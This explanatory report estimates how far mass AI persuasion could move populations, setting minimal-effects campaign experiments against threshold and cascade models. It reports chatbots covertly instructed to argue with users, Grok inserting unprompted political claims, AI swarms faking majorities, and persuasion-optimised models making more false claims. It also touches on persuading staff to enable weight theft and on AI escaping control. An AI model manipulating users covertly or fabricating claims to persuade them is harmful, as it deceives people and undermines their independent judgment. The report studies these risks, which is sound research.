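# Minimal Effects or Cascades: Estimating What Mass AI Persuasion Can Do

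## What is being estimated, and why do two bodies of research disagree?

Mass AI persuasion is the use of AI systems, mostly chatbots and other programs that write fluent text, to change what large numbers of people believe or do. This report estimates how far one actor, such as a government or the company behind a popular chatbot, could move a population by using AI to argue with millions of people at once or to pose as millions of people online. Researchers who measure the effects of political campaigns tend to expect very little movement. Researchers who model riots, strikes and revolutions argue that the effect depends on the population, and that a small push can occasionally change a whole society.

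In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, which may have been a crude attempt at mass persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites the episode as an example of a common fear that a company can rewrite its chatbot's instructions to steer users who never raised the subject.

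Persuading a population differs from persuading one well-placed person. Anna Gausen, in the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, defines persuasion as a model's ability to convince users directly to adopt beliefs or take actions, and treats influence over humans as a step toward other dangers, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). Stealing weights may require persuading only one employee, whereas the estimates in this report concern millions of people, most of whom have no special access.

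### Opinions, acts and sudden change

"Moving a population" can mean changing people's private opinions, changing what they do, such as how they vote or whether they sign, donate, march or stay at home, or causing sudden change in a norm, government or institution, as when a regime that looked secure falls within weeks. Most accounts of catastrophe involve the second or third, because even if everyone in a country came to like a policy slightly more, that would not be a disaster if nobody acted on it.

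Opinions and actions also respond to different things. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had 14,779 British adults talk with an AI model for about seven minutes. Some of the models argued for a real petition and others chatted about a neutral topic. In the second of two experiments, people who heard the argument were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than those who had the neutral chat. But an AI version's effect on opinions was at most weakly correlated with its effect on signing. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second, though with so few versions to compare, the study could have missed a moderate link.

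Other results from the same experiments suggest the same thing, though. Packing the conversation with facts did well at changing opinions but was the worst of the eight strategies at winning signatures. The conversations mostly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, while most signatures came from people who already did. Someone might therefore get people to act without changing many minds. But signing a petition takes little effort, so these results don't show whether a conversation could get anyone to do something demanding or dangerous.

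Sudden change is the hardest of the three to study because researchers cannot randomly assign countries to have a revolution. Estimates have to rely on models, laboratory experiments with small groups, and history.

### Measuring an average effect

Political scientists and psychologists who study persuasion rely on randomised experiments. They randomly assign some people to receive a message and others not to, then compare the two groups. The average difference in opinion or behaviour is the persuasion effect. To estimate what a campaign could do to a country, they multiply this effect by the number of people reached, so a message that raises support by one percentage point among ten million people produces 100,000 extra supporters. In most field experiments, campaign contact has had an effect near zero on votes in general elections, which is why scholars in this tradition speak of "minimal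 effects".

The experiment by Velez and colleagues illustrates nearly every term that this work uses. They built a chatbot service, let registered voters from three American states use it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to groups. For eight weeks, some participants had a chatbot with undisclosed instructions to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The others had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject inside a survey.

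Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary. In this experiment, one standard deviation was roughly 1.4 points on a five-point scale, so the covert chatbot moved the average answer by 0.05 points and the open conversation moved it by 0.49. Standard deviations make it possible to compare experiments that asked different questions on different scales.

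A shift on an attitude scale is a poor guide to votes, because a person can move along the scale without changing sides. Velez and colleagues therefore treated one of their questions, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as an imaginary ballot, counting support as a yes and neutral or opposed answers as a no. The covert chatbot moved the vote by 1 percentage point (a rise from 40% to 41% is one point), and the open conversation moved it by 21. Standard deviations can't be converted into percentage points at a fixed rate, because someone who goes from strong opposition to neutrality raises the average on the scale without adding a vote, while someone who goes from neutral to mildly in favour adds one. The 95% interval for the 1-point effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on the imaginary ballot could be zero.

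Each of these numbers is an intent-to-treat effect, an average over everyone assigned to a message, including people the message never reached. In the covert group, 40% never had a conversation in which basic income came up. The intent-to-treat average is normally the right one for a question about whole populations, because a campaign gains nothing from the people it misses.

Sometimes the effect on the people reached also matters. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a methods guide, explains the calculation with a simple case. Researchers assign 100 people to a programme, 80 take part, and the average score of all 100 ends up 40 points above that of a comparison group. If the 20 who stayed away gained nothing, the effect on the 80 is 40 divided by 0.8, or 50 points. The covert chatbot's instructions raised the share of people who heard its argument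 by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect on those people of about 0.07 standard deviations, still only a fifth of what the open conversation achieved.

The political scientist John Zaller described persuasion as two steps, in which a person must receive a message and then accept it. The covert chatbot failed at both, since many people never heard its argument and those who did barely changed their minds. In a survey experiment, researchers recruit people and show them a message or have them hold a conversation, which guarantees the first step and measures the second. A field experiment randomly assigns messages to people in their ordinary lives, so the effect depends on both steps. The eight-week test was not quite a pure field experiment, because the researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week.

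Receiving the message may be the more important step when the target is a population. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cautions that exposure to digital content varies far more than the persuasive force of each exposure. Reaching a much larger audience therefore has more effect than making a slightly better argument.

### When people react to one another

Multiplying an average effect by a headcount assumes that each person decides alone. Sociologists and economists who study collective behaviour drop that assumption. They usually start from Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), which considers choices between two options where the costs and benefits depend on how many others choose the same way. The standard example is joining a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows.

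A person's threshold is the share of others who must act or speak before that person will do so too. A cascade is a chain in which each person's change brings others to their thresholds, so change spreads without further pushing. A tipping point is the point past which a small further push moves a population to a different stable state.

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square. One will riot unprompted, one will join after seeing one rioter, one after seeing two, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the next joins, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the person who needed to see one rioter is replaced by someone who needs to see two, the first person still breaks a window but nobody follows. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a newspaper would describe the first as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them. Granovetter concluded that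 counting preferences is not enough to determine the outcome. In the first crowd, one person's decision produced 100 rioters. Economists call this ratio of the total change to the change directly caused by the initial push a social multiplier.

### How both can be true

The two groups study different stages of one process. Persuasion experiments measure how far a message shifts an individual. Granovetter set aside where preferences come from and worked out what happens once people have them. A message that makes each person slightly more willing to act could therefore have almost any effect on how many people act, depending on how thresholds are spread through the population.

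Suppose we persuade one randomly chosen member of the second crowd to join after seeing one fewer rioter. For 98 of the 100 people, this changes nothing. The other two are waiting to see two rioters, and if either becomes willing to join after seeing one, everybody riots. Over many repetitions, the average gain is about two extra rioters per person persuaded, although each trial adds either no rioters or the whole rest of the crowd. A researcher who ran 20 trials would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no effect in any of them.

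A cascade could also coexist with a small measured effect in a second way. The usual experiment compares people who got a message with people in the same society who did not. If the first group sets off a change that spreads through both groups, the difference between them stays small even though the whole society changes. But researchers would also measure a small effect if nothing were spreading, so a small effect is not evidence of a cascade.

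Much therefore depends on how strongly people react to each other on the issue. Chain reactions are less likely with private opinions and secret ballots than with protests or public statements, though Granovetter included voting as a possible case, since people may back a candidate who seems to be winning. AI could also affect whether people reach their thresholds without persuading anyone, because fake accounts change how many others seem to have already acted or spoken. In 2026, researchers warned that coordinated swarms of AI agents could create the false appearance of a majority.

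### How persuasion became an AI-safety concern

AI-safety writers were discussing whether AI persuasion might threaten whole societies before most people had used a capable chatbot. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Persuasion Tools* (2020) considered programs that analyse audiences, choose what people read, chat with them, or coach a human persuader. Kokotajlo argued that such tools could become powerful before artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, because persuasion does not require general intelligence and a program, unlike a human, can learn from millions of conversations. Ideologies with the best tools would keep and recruit members more easily, and those that grew would have more money and data to improve their tools. The world might end up with fewer and stronger ideologies, which would make societies worse at noticing and solving problems, including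 those that AI creates.

Kokotajlo labelled all this speculation. In the post, he predicts slow progress in persuasion, improving defences and a modest overall shift. He gives only a 5% chance that the problem is more important than AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He later called the post's subtitle, which refers to AI takeover, a mistake.

But Kokotajlo maintained that modest effects would be enough, and that an analysis tool that made an idea spread 10% better would be "a big deal". Repeated sharing supports this, because a 10% advantage in every round would grow to a factor of about 2.6 after ten rounds. One reader objected that rival persuaders would all push people towards whichever values spread most easily, and that those values are probably common already. Kokotajlo replied that technology may now change faster than ideas can adapt to it.

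Beth Barnes, another AI-safety researcher, developed the case in 2021, drawing heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman. Barnes argued that the supply of personal attention limits persuasion today. Friends and partners probably shape people's views far more than advertisements do, and AI could supply that kind of company to everyone. Training the AI to persuade would also be affordable. At $20 an hour, $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations with people who then report their opinions.

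Barnes defined a highly persuasive AI as one that, about half the time, left people trusting it above their other sources for the next few days, even though they knew it might be lying. A moderately persuasive one might be a companion with as much influence as a charismatic and opinionated spouse, or an assistant so reliable in daily matters that people let it filter their news. Barnes gave the first a 15% chance, and each of the others a 30% chance, of being feasible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, and called these "very made-up numbers". Barnes feared that the result would be stable authoritarian rule, or groups so closed to one another that they could no longer cooperate.

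Barnes conceded knowing of no clear example of an easy, scalable way to influence people, and thought the impact of social media persuasion was probably overblown. Barnes also noted that only about 5% of Americans had switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017, and argued that evolution should have left people hard to manipulate in short encounters with strangers, since those who were easy to fool would have been at a disadvantage. Barnes judged the whole threat from persuasion to be perhaps ten times smaller than the threat from AI systems that escape human control.

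Both arguments can hold without a large average effect, but they depend on a feedback loop. In Kokotajlo's, an ideology that gains members also gains better tools. In Barnes's, there is a point of no return after which whoever controls the persuasive systems can also capture any attempt to check whether those systems are truthful. Neither writer estimated how strong the feedback would be. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an expert review, reports measurable changes of belief in experiments but still little evidence that AI-generated content is manipulating people at scale. This lack of evidence counts against the idea that large effects are already adding up person by person. It is much weaker evidence against a cascade, because a population close to one can look the same as a stable population.

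## How much do political campaigns change votes?

The belief that campaigns change few votes goes back to a study of the 1940 presidential race, in which Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet repeatedly interviewed residents of Erie County, Ohio. They found that the campaign mostly strengthened existing preferences and converted few voters. In 1960, Joseph Klapper reviewed research on the mass media and reached much the same conclusion about media in general. Political scientists came to call this the "minimal effects" thesis.

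Critics pointed out that two effective campaigns could produce the same pattern. If one side's advertising wins 50,000 votes and the other side's reply wins them back, the totals don't change even though both campaigns worked. Many later reviews rejected minimal effects altogether. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, replied that these reviews relied mainly on observational studies, in which nobody assigns the messages at random, studies of primary elections, and experiments that questioned voters long before election day.

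### Forty-nine field experiments

Kalla and Broockman looked for every public study that could credibly isolate the effect of mail, phone calls, door-to-door canvassing, leaflets, television or online advertisements on Americans' choice of candidate. They also asked mailing lists and other researchers for unpublished work. This gave them 40 studies, most of them randomised, and they added nine of their own.

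They expressed each result as a percentage-point change in vote share and ignored subgroups that researchers had picked out after seeing the results. Where they could, they used the effect on people the campaign reached, which is usually larger than the intent-to-treat effect. They then averaged the estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones and allowing the true effect to differ from one election to another.

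For contact within two months of a general election, the average effect was 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.29 to 0.55. That is about one vote for every 800 people contacted, or about one for every 175 at the upper end of the interval. Only two of the 29 estimates were statistically significant. Kalla and Broockman also learned of at least five more experiments that had found no effect and had not been written up.

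Kalla and Broockman ran nine studies of their own to address a gap in this evidence. Face-to-face conversation ought to be the most persuasive kind of contact, but the earlier studies of it were too small to be informative. They worked with Working America, an organisation that sends canvassers door to door. Voters first enrolled in online surveys that covered dozens of topics, so that few would connect the questions with the later visit. Canvassers then held a persuasive conversation with some of these voters and a conversation about something else with the rest, and everyone who had answered the door received a follow-up survey. In the experiments that measured opinion in the last two months of the 2016 race, the pooled effect was −0.005 standard deviations, or about a quarter of a point in the opposite direction to the one intended, with a margin of error of about two points. Adding these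 studies to the earlier ones on personal contact gave a pooled effect of 0.58 points, again with an interval that includes zero.

Working America's canvassing could be effective. It raised support for the group's candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, and it raised turnout in North Carolina in 2016 by nearly two points, more than door-to-door visits usually achieve.

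### Where campaigns did move votes

Campaigns on ballot measures, in which people vote directly on a policy, moved votes by an average of 3.2 points (interval 1.4 to 5.0). The average in primaries was 4.5 points (interval −1.4 to 10.4). Kalla and Broockman describe both results as clear, but the wide interval for primaries makes that result much less secure. Voters in both kinds of election have no party label to guide them.

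Early contact also worked for a while. Kalla and Broockman found four campaigns in which researchers measured opinion soon after an early contact and again later. The second measurement came close to or just after election day, except for the television advertisements, where it came about a week later, many months before the general election. In all but the Washington campaign, researchers also tested a contact close to the election. The effects below are in percentage points, and only those in the first column differ reliably from zero.

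| Campaign | Early contact, asked soon after | Early contact, asked later | Late contact, asked soon after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailers in state legislative races | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television advertisements for Rick Perry, running for governor of Texas | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing in the 2016 Ohio Senate race | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing in a 2015 special election in Washington state | 5.8 | 1.9 | not tested |

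Luck may explain part of the drop, since an early result that is unusually large by chance will usually be smaller when the test is repeated. But the same drop occurred with mail, television and canvassing, and the late contacts failed too.

The last exception is unusually careful targeting. Before the 2008 Senate election in Oregon, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters and wrote to those who agreed with it that the Republican senator did not consistently share their position. The letters moved votes by 3.9 points. In 2016 Working America used its early experiments to learn which voters responded and then concentrated on them. According to a short summary by Kalla and Broockman (2017), this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race than targeting by polls and intuition would have. That figure is less reliable than the others, because the researchers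 compared voters canvassers happened to reach with voters they didn't. Kalla and Broockman warn that all the late successes could be flukes, and they doubt that many campaigns could copy them, because most voters never answer a survey. A company whose chatbot already talks to millions of people would not face that obstacle.

### Fifty-nine tests of advertisements

How much targeting could achieve depends on how much persuasion varies across people and messages. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, measured this variation by repeating one experiment through the 2016 presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks, they recruited a new sample of Americans and showed some of them current campaign ads and others a car insurance ad. Everyone then rated the candidates and said how they would vote. In total, 34,000 people took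 part in 59 experiments on 49 ads.

The average advertisement shifted a candidate's rating by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, about as much as a chatbot shifted opinion through eight weeks of covert argument in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. The average advertisement shifted voting intention by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

Coppock and colleagues then compared the effects of attack and promotional advertisements, candidates' and outside groups' advertisements, and advertisements in battleground and other states. They also compared the effects on Democrats, Republicans and independents. None of these comparisons showed a large difference. Democrats responded more to advertisements for their own side, but Republicans didn't. The true effects on voting intention varied with a standard deviation of about 2 points, which would put most advertisements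 between −3 and +5 points. A campaign that could always pick the advertisements at the top of that range would gain something useful in a close race, but nothing in the study identified them in advance.

The experiments also help explain why earlier researchers believed that the right message for the right audience could have a large effect. Each week's sample was about 1,000 people, so a few results looked large by chance. The largest positive effect on a candidate's rating was 0.43 points, according to the paper's later *Errata*, nearly nine times the average. If journals had published only the significant results, readers would have looked for something special about those advertisements.

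Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns did better in primaries than in general elections, whereas in Coppock and colleagues' data, advertisements moved ratings by 0.12 points more in the general election. The latter difference is not statistically significant. Coppock and colleagues also measured opinion minutes after people watched, so their results would not reflect any later fading.

### Why the effects are small

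Party loyalty is the oldest explanation. Americans' views on issues now line up with their party much more closely than they once did, so campaigns rarely have a fact that would give someone a reason to switch. The ballot-measure results fit this. But loyalty does not seem to stop people from responding to arguments. *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues (2023)* describes an experiment with 48 messages on 24 policy issues, in which some participants learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the other side. The leader's position often moved opinions more than the arguments did, but the researchers found no sign that it made the arguments less effective.

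Campaign messages may also have little effect because voters have already heard the information in them. Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small*, tested this explanation against loyalty in four survey experiments with 113,742 people during the 2020 presidential race. Voters knew far more about Trump, then the president, than about Biden. Messages about Biden worked much better than messages about Trump, as expected if familiarity limits persuasion, whereas loyalty should have blocked both. Criticism of Trump on a particular subject lowered people's ratings of him on that subject but barely changed their overall opinion of him. Specific, factual messages also did better than the vague attacks that campaigns often use.

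What people already know would limit an AI much more when it argued about a famous politician than when it argued about an obscure policy. An AI can also draw on more facts than a leaflet contains, and it can find out during a conversation which of them are new to the person. Velez and colleagues chose universal basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it, which should make persuasion easier, and they still found only a small effect.

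Rival campaigns are another possible cause. Kalla, quoted in Shady Side Academy's *Alumni Profile*, described campaigns as "almost canceling each other out". In the field experiments, an opponent doesn't know which voters a researcher has assigned to receive a message, so it can't reply to those voters alone, and any effect should still show up when the groups are compared. But voters in either group may be hard to move further if they have already heard both sides. Experiments on how politicians frame issues support this, since stressing one consideration loses much or all of its effect once people hear the competing one. An AI would meet the same resistance in a country with a free press and several competing chatbots, but much less where one government controlled both the press and the chatbots.

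Campaign effects can also fade quickly. Perry's television advertisements lost their effect within a week. Campaigns can repeat their messages, and Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) note in *Dynamic Persuasion* that researchers have generally assumed that the effects of partisan media fade quickly after a single exposure but build up with repetition. AI's most obvious advantage is in repetition, because a chatbot can return to a subject every week at almost no cost. Yet seven weekly surveys during the covert-chatbot experiment found no clear evidence of a growing effect.

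The remaining cause is attention, and John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) explains why it is so hard to overcome. The chance that a message changes someone's mind is the chance that they receive it multiplied by the chance that they then accept it. People who follow politics closely receive most messages, but they know enough to reject those that conflict with their values. People who ignore politics would be easier to persuade, but they seldom hear the message.

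Suppose people who follow politics closely receive 90% of campaign messages and accept 5% of those, so they have a 4.5% chance of changing their minds. People who pay no attention receive 10% and accept 40%, for a 4% chance. Moderately attentive people receive 50% and accept 20%, for a 10% chance. A campaign is therefore most likely to persuade moderately attentive people, and making a message more convincing has little effect on people who rarely see it.

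Campaigns reduce their chances of changing votes by advertising mostly to their own supporters, as most presidential ads did in a large 2020 trial described in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*. The most common ads in that trial were appeals for money. Campaign messages may also have less effect when people are already hearing a lot about the election. *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, VoteAmerica's reanalysis of 240 field experiments on getting people to vote, finds weaker effects in high-profile elections.

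Voters missing the message can't be the whole explanation, because canvassers spoke to them in person and still had no effect. It would still limit AI in some settings. A chatbot can reach people who avoid the news, because they also use it for things like recipes and homework, but it needs an opening to bring up politics. In a study by Velez and colleagues, only a third of the people assigned to hear covert arguments about basic income had heard any after five weeks. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic questions to ask, but still reached only 60%.

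### Does a small effect mean that persuasion is weak?

The campaign experiments measure the effect of one more message on people who may have already heard hundreds. Coppock and colleagues make this point about their own study, which added a single advertisement to a race in which hundreds of thousands aired. If ten contacts each gained a campaign half a point and their effects added up, the campaign would gain five points, but few experiments could detect the half-point effect of one contact. In an evenly split electorate, with no other information about the voters, a researcher would need roughly 157,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

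It is uncertain whether such effects add up. Coppock and colleagues suggest that they might, because an extra advertisement worked about as well in battleground states, where people had already seen many, as elsewhere. This holds for candidates' ratings, but the estimated effect on voting intention was 1.7 points lower in battleground states. That difference is larger than the average effect, though not statistically significant. The data are too noisy to show whether the hundredth advertisement works as well as the tenth.

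The evidence has a bigger gap on one-sided messaging. Kalla and Broockman's theory implies that such messaging should persuade more, since they attribute the success of early contact to the absence of competing messages. But their evidence comes from elections in which voters heard from two well-funded parties and a free press, so it can't show what a government could do if it controlled most of what people heard. It doesn't cover slow change either. Kalla and Broockman point to the growing acceptance of gay and transgender Americans, and suggest that years of advocacy, together with younger generations replacing older ones, can produce large shifts that no single contact would.

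Defenders of minimal effects have good replies to some of this. The effects of Perry's advertisements faded many months before the general election, so fading does not require a rival campaign at full strength. If voters were saturated, ballot measures and competitive primaries should have shown no effects either. Most of the voters Working America visited had also received no other persuasive visit. Nickerson and Rogers (2020), in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, add that studies which isolate one element of a campaign probably overstate its effect, because real politics is noisier and voters' party identities are fully active. A field experiment in the 2024 election supports this view. Thad Kousser and colleagues ran a public information campaign among conservative voters in Texas, according to Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns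 did not increase trust*. The campaign did not raise general confidence in elections, although survey experiments had found large effects from similar messages.

The strongest recent evidence comes from trials that removed a whole stream of messages. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen people for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, in samples of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. They detected no effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout, opinions of the candidates or campaign donations. The effects of the two parties' advertisements could have cancelled out, but the researchers also found no effect among Democrats and Republicans separately. Each party advertised mainly to its own side, so each group lost mostly its own party's advertisements. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram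 on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports another trial from the same campaign, in which staying off the platforms altogether in the last stretch had little or no effect on political views or on beliefs about election fraud.

Both trials lasted weeks rather than years, and the people around each participant kept seeing the usual material. Failing to detect an effect also doesn't mean there was none. A Cato Institute research brief on the advertising trial gives an upper limit of 30 net votes per $1,000 of extra spending, compared with an earlier estimate of 6 for television. If that upper rate held as spending grew, $10 million would gain 300,000 net votes, or about 0.2% of all votes cast in 2020. Biden's margins in the three closest states he won that year added up to about 43,000 votes, so an effect this small could still have decided the election.

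## How persuasive is AI in a conversation people were asked to hold?

In survey experiments, a few minutes of conversation with a chatbot change political opinions far more than campaign messages usually do. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest set of these experiments, with 76,977 British adults. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about nine minutes with an AI model instructed to argue for one position, and then rated the statement again. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues. On average, people moved 9.4 points further towards the model's position than a control group that had no persuasive conversation, although this average doesn't show how many people changed sides.

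Opinions of well-known candidates seem harder to move. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports similar experiments during the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, in which a model argued for one of the two leading candidates. According to Particle.news' *Peer-Reviewed Studies Find AI Chatbots Can Shift Voter Preferences*, the American conversations shifted ratings of the candidates by nearly four points, and the shifts in Canada and Poland were larger. A conversation about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs moved people by 10 to 15 points, which fits the greater success of ballot-measure campaigns in field experiments. Four points is still a lot for a presidential candidate, since the average advertisement that Coppock and colleagues tested moved a candidate's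 rating by the equivalent of about 1.2 points out of 100.

### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

That comparison mixes experiments from different years with different participants. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) makes a direct comparison. Kalla also co-wrote the review that found almost no effect of campaign contact in general elections. In August 2025, they randomly assigned Americans to watch an unrelated video, to watch a real advocate argue for 30 to 60 seconds that illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition, or to discuss the question with a chatbot. The advocate's video raised the share of people in support by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. The chatbots' effect is close to the 21 points gained by a single open conversation in the experiment by Velez and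 colleagues, where eight weeks of covert argument gained one point.

The group's second comparison, on raising the minimum wage, is weaker evidence because a technical fault showed people a blank page instead of the human advocate's video. The researchers instead used an estimate from their own 2025 study, adjusted for differences between the two samples. The chatbots moved 13.6% of people to their side, compared with an adjusted 5.9% for the video.

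In that 2025 study, which used an older model, Claude 3.5, the group found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. They attribute the change since then to progress in AI. That is probably part of the explanation, but the video lasted under a minute, while the typical chatbot wrote 614 words over seven exchanges. A campaign that could hold someone's attention for that long by other means might also do better than its advertisements.

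In November 2025 Chen and colleagues tested newer models on both issues, always arguing against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won over 18.7% of people, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%. All four were more persuasive when they argued for the more liberal position. The cause might be the models, the people who held the conservative position, or the choice of issues, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

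### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the models, their training and their instructions to compare how much each change added to persuasion. The gains below are in points on the 100-point agreement scale.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 holds a conversation instead of sending a 200-word message | 3.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, of similar size but with different later training | 3.5 |
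| Another model picks the most persuasive reply, for freely available models | 2.3 |
| The same method, for models that companies had already refined | 0.6 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence, instead of simply to persuade | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| Information about the individual user | 0.4 |

Post-training, which shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from a large body of text, mattered more than the model's size. The researchers built their own version by training a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive each reply would be. At every turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, the copy scored them, and the system sent the highest-scoring one. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the 2024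 version of GPT-4o. So a group with modest resources could build a strong persuader without a large company's permission.

The effect of size was less certain among the companies' own models. Ten times more computing power added an estimated 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. The later experiments don't suggest a sudden rise either. Models up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 moved people by about 13 points in experiments that ended in May 2026, compared with 11.8 for the best model in the earlier study. This comparison is rough because the two studies covered different issues, and neither included the stronger models released later in 2026.

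The small gain from personalisation is surprising, because many fears about AI persuasion involve a message designed for each voter. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It found no clear advantage for interactive messages either, which conflicts with the 3.6-point gain from conversation. The study that found that gain was larger and could detect smaller differences, so its result deserves more weight.

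Combining the best model, instructions, training and personal information would move people by an estimated 15.9 points on average, and by about 26 points among those who initially disagreed.

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Kobi Hackenburg's team compared AI with people who had strong incentives to win. They included 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight paid hours to research them. The most persuasive contestants in each expert group won prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were typing to a person or an AI.

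| Persuaders | Effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI won on all ten issues, and no individual contestant reliably beat it. Among people who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person. Coaching let 43 debaters study their past conversations and see what the AI would have written at any moment. Their persuasive effect rose by one point, which was not statistically significant.

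Limiting the AI's speed and message length made more difference. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds, whereas the AI had written 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

This suggests that the AI does not argue better than an expert when both have the same time and number of words. But a real campaign would have no reason to slow the AI down. Human campaigners could also do better than they did in the experiment, which stopped contestants from pasting text or typing while they waited for a reply. An organisation could recover some of the lost speed by using prepared answers, and the canvassers presumably do much of their work in person.

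### Do facts do the persuading?

Hackenburg's team attributes the AI's advantage to the number of checkable factual claims it makes in a conversation. In the 2025 study, each extra claim was associated with a gain of 0.3 points, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in effect between versions. In the contest with experts, slowing the AI cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12 and reduced its effect by 4.2 points. The difference in the number of claims could account for the whole gap between humans and AI.

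Those two results also suggest diminishing returns. The slowed AI made 25 fewer claims and was 4.2 points less persuasive, or about 0.17 points per claim, a little over half the rate in the earlier study. The comparison is rough, partly because slowing the AI also shortened its messages and made people wait. However, the researchers found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words.

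Lin and colleagues tested the same idea by forbidding their chatbots to use facts and evidence. This cut the chatbots' effect by more than half, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban might make a model worse at conversation generally, so the smaller effect doesn't necessarily show that persuasion depends on facts.

They also found conflicting evidence in their own experiments. In the first, they gave models the fact-heavy instructions from Hackenburg's 2025 study and found no overall gain over a plain request to persuade. On immigration, the plain request had a slightly larger effect, 21.0 percentage points against 19.6. The second experiment again showed no overall gain, but the models differed. The fact-heavy instructions seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5, though by less than the margin of error, and cut GPT-5's effect from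 20.4 points to 11.0. Under the plain request, GPT-5 often urged people to act, for example by contacting a representative. Attitudes changed more in conversations with more of this urging, but not in conversations that cited more numbers and named more sources.

The link between urging action and persuasion could run in the other direction, because a chatbot may suggest signing a petition only after someone has started to agree. The results on instructions don't have this problem, because the researchers assigned the instructions at random. Those results show that asking a model for more evidence does not reliably make it more persuasive. The number of claims still explains well why a fast AI is more persuasive than a slow one and why some versions are more persuasive than others. It is less useful for deciding how to instruct a particular new model, which may already argue effectively.

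### What happens to accuracy

Models that make more claims also tend to make more false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims with an AI that could search the web, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But when they told the newer GPT-4o to argue with facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

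David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, suspects that a chatbot pushed to make more and more claims eventually runs out of true ones and starts inventing them, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). The researchers found no sign that the false claims themselves made chatbots more persuasive. When they told one model to use made-up information, its claims became slightly less accurate and it was no more persuasive.

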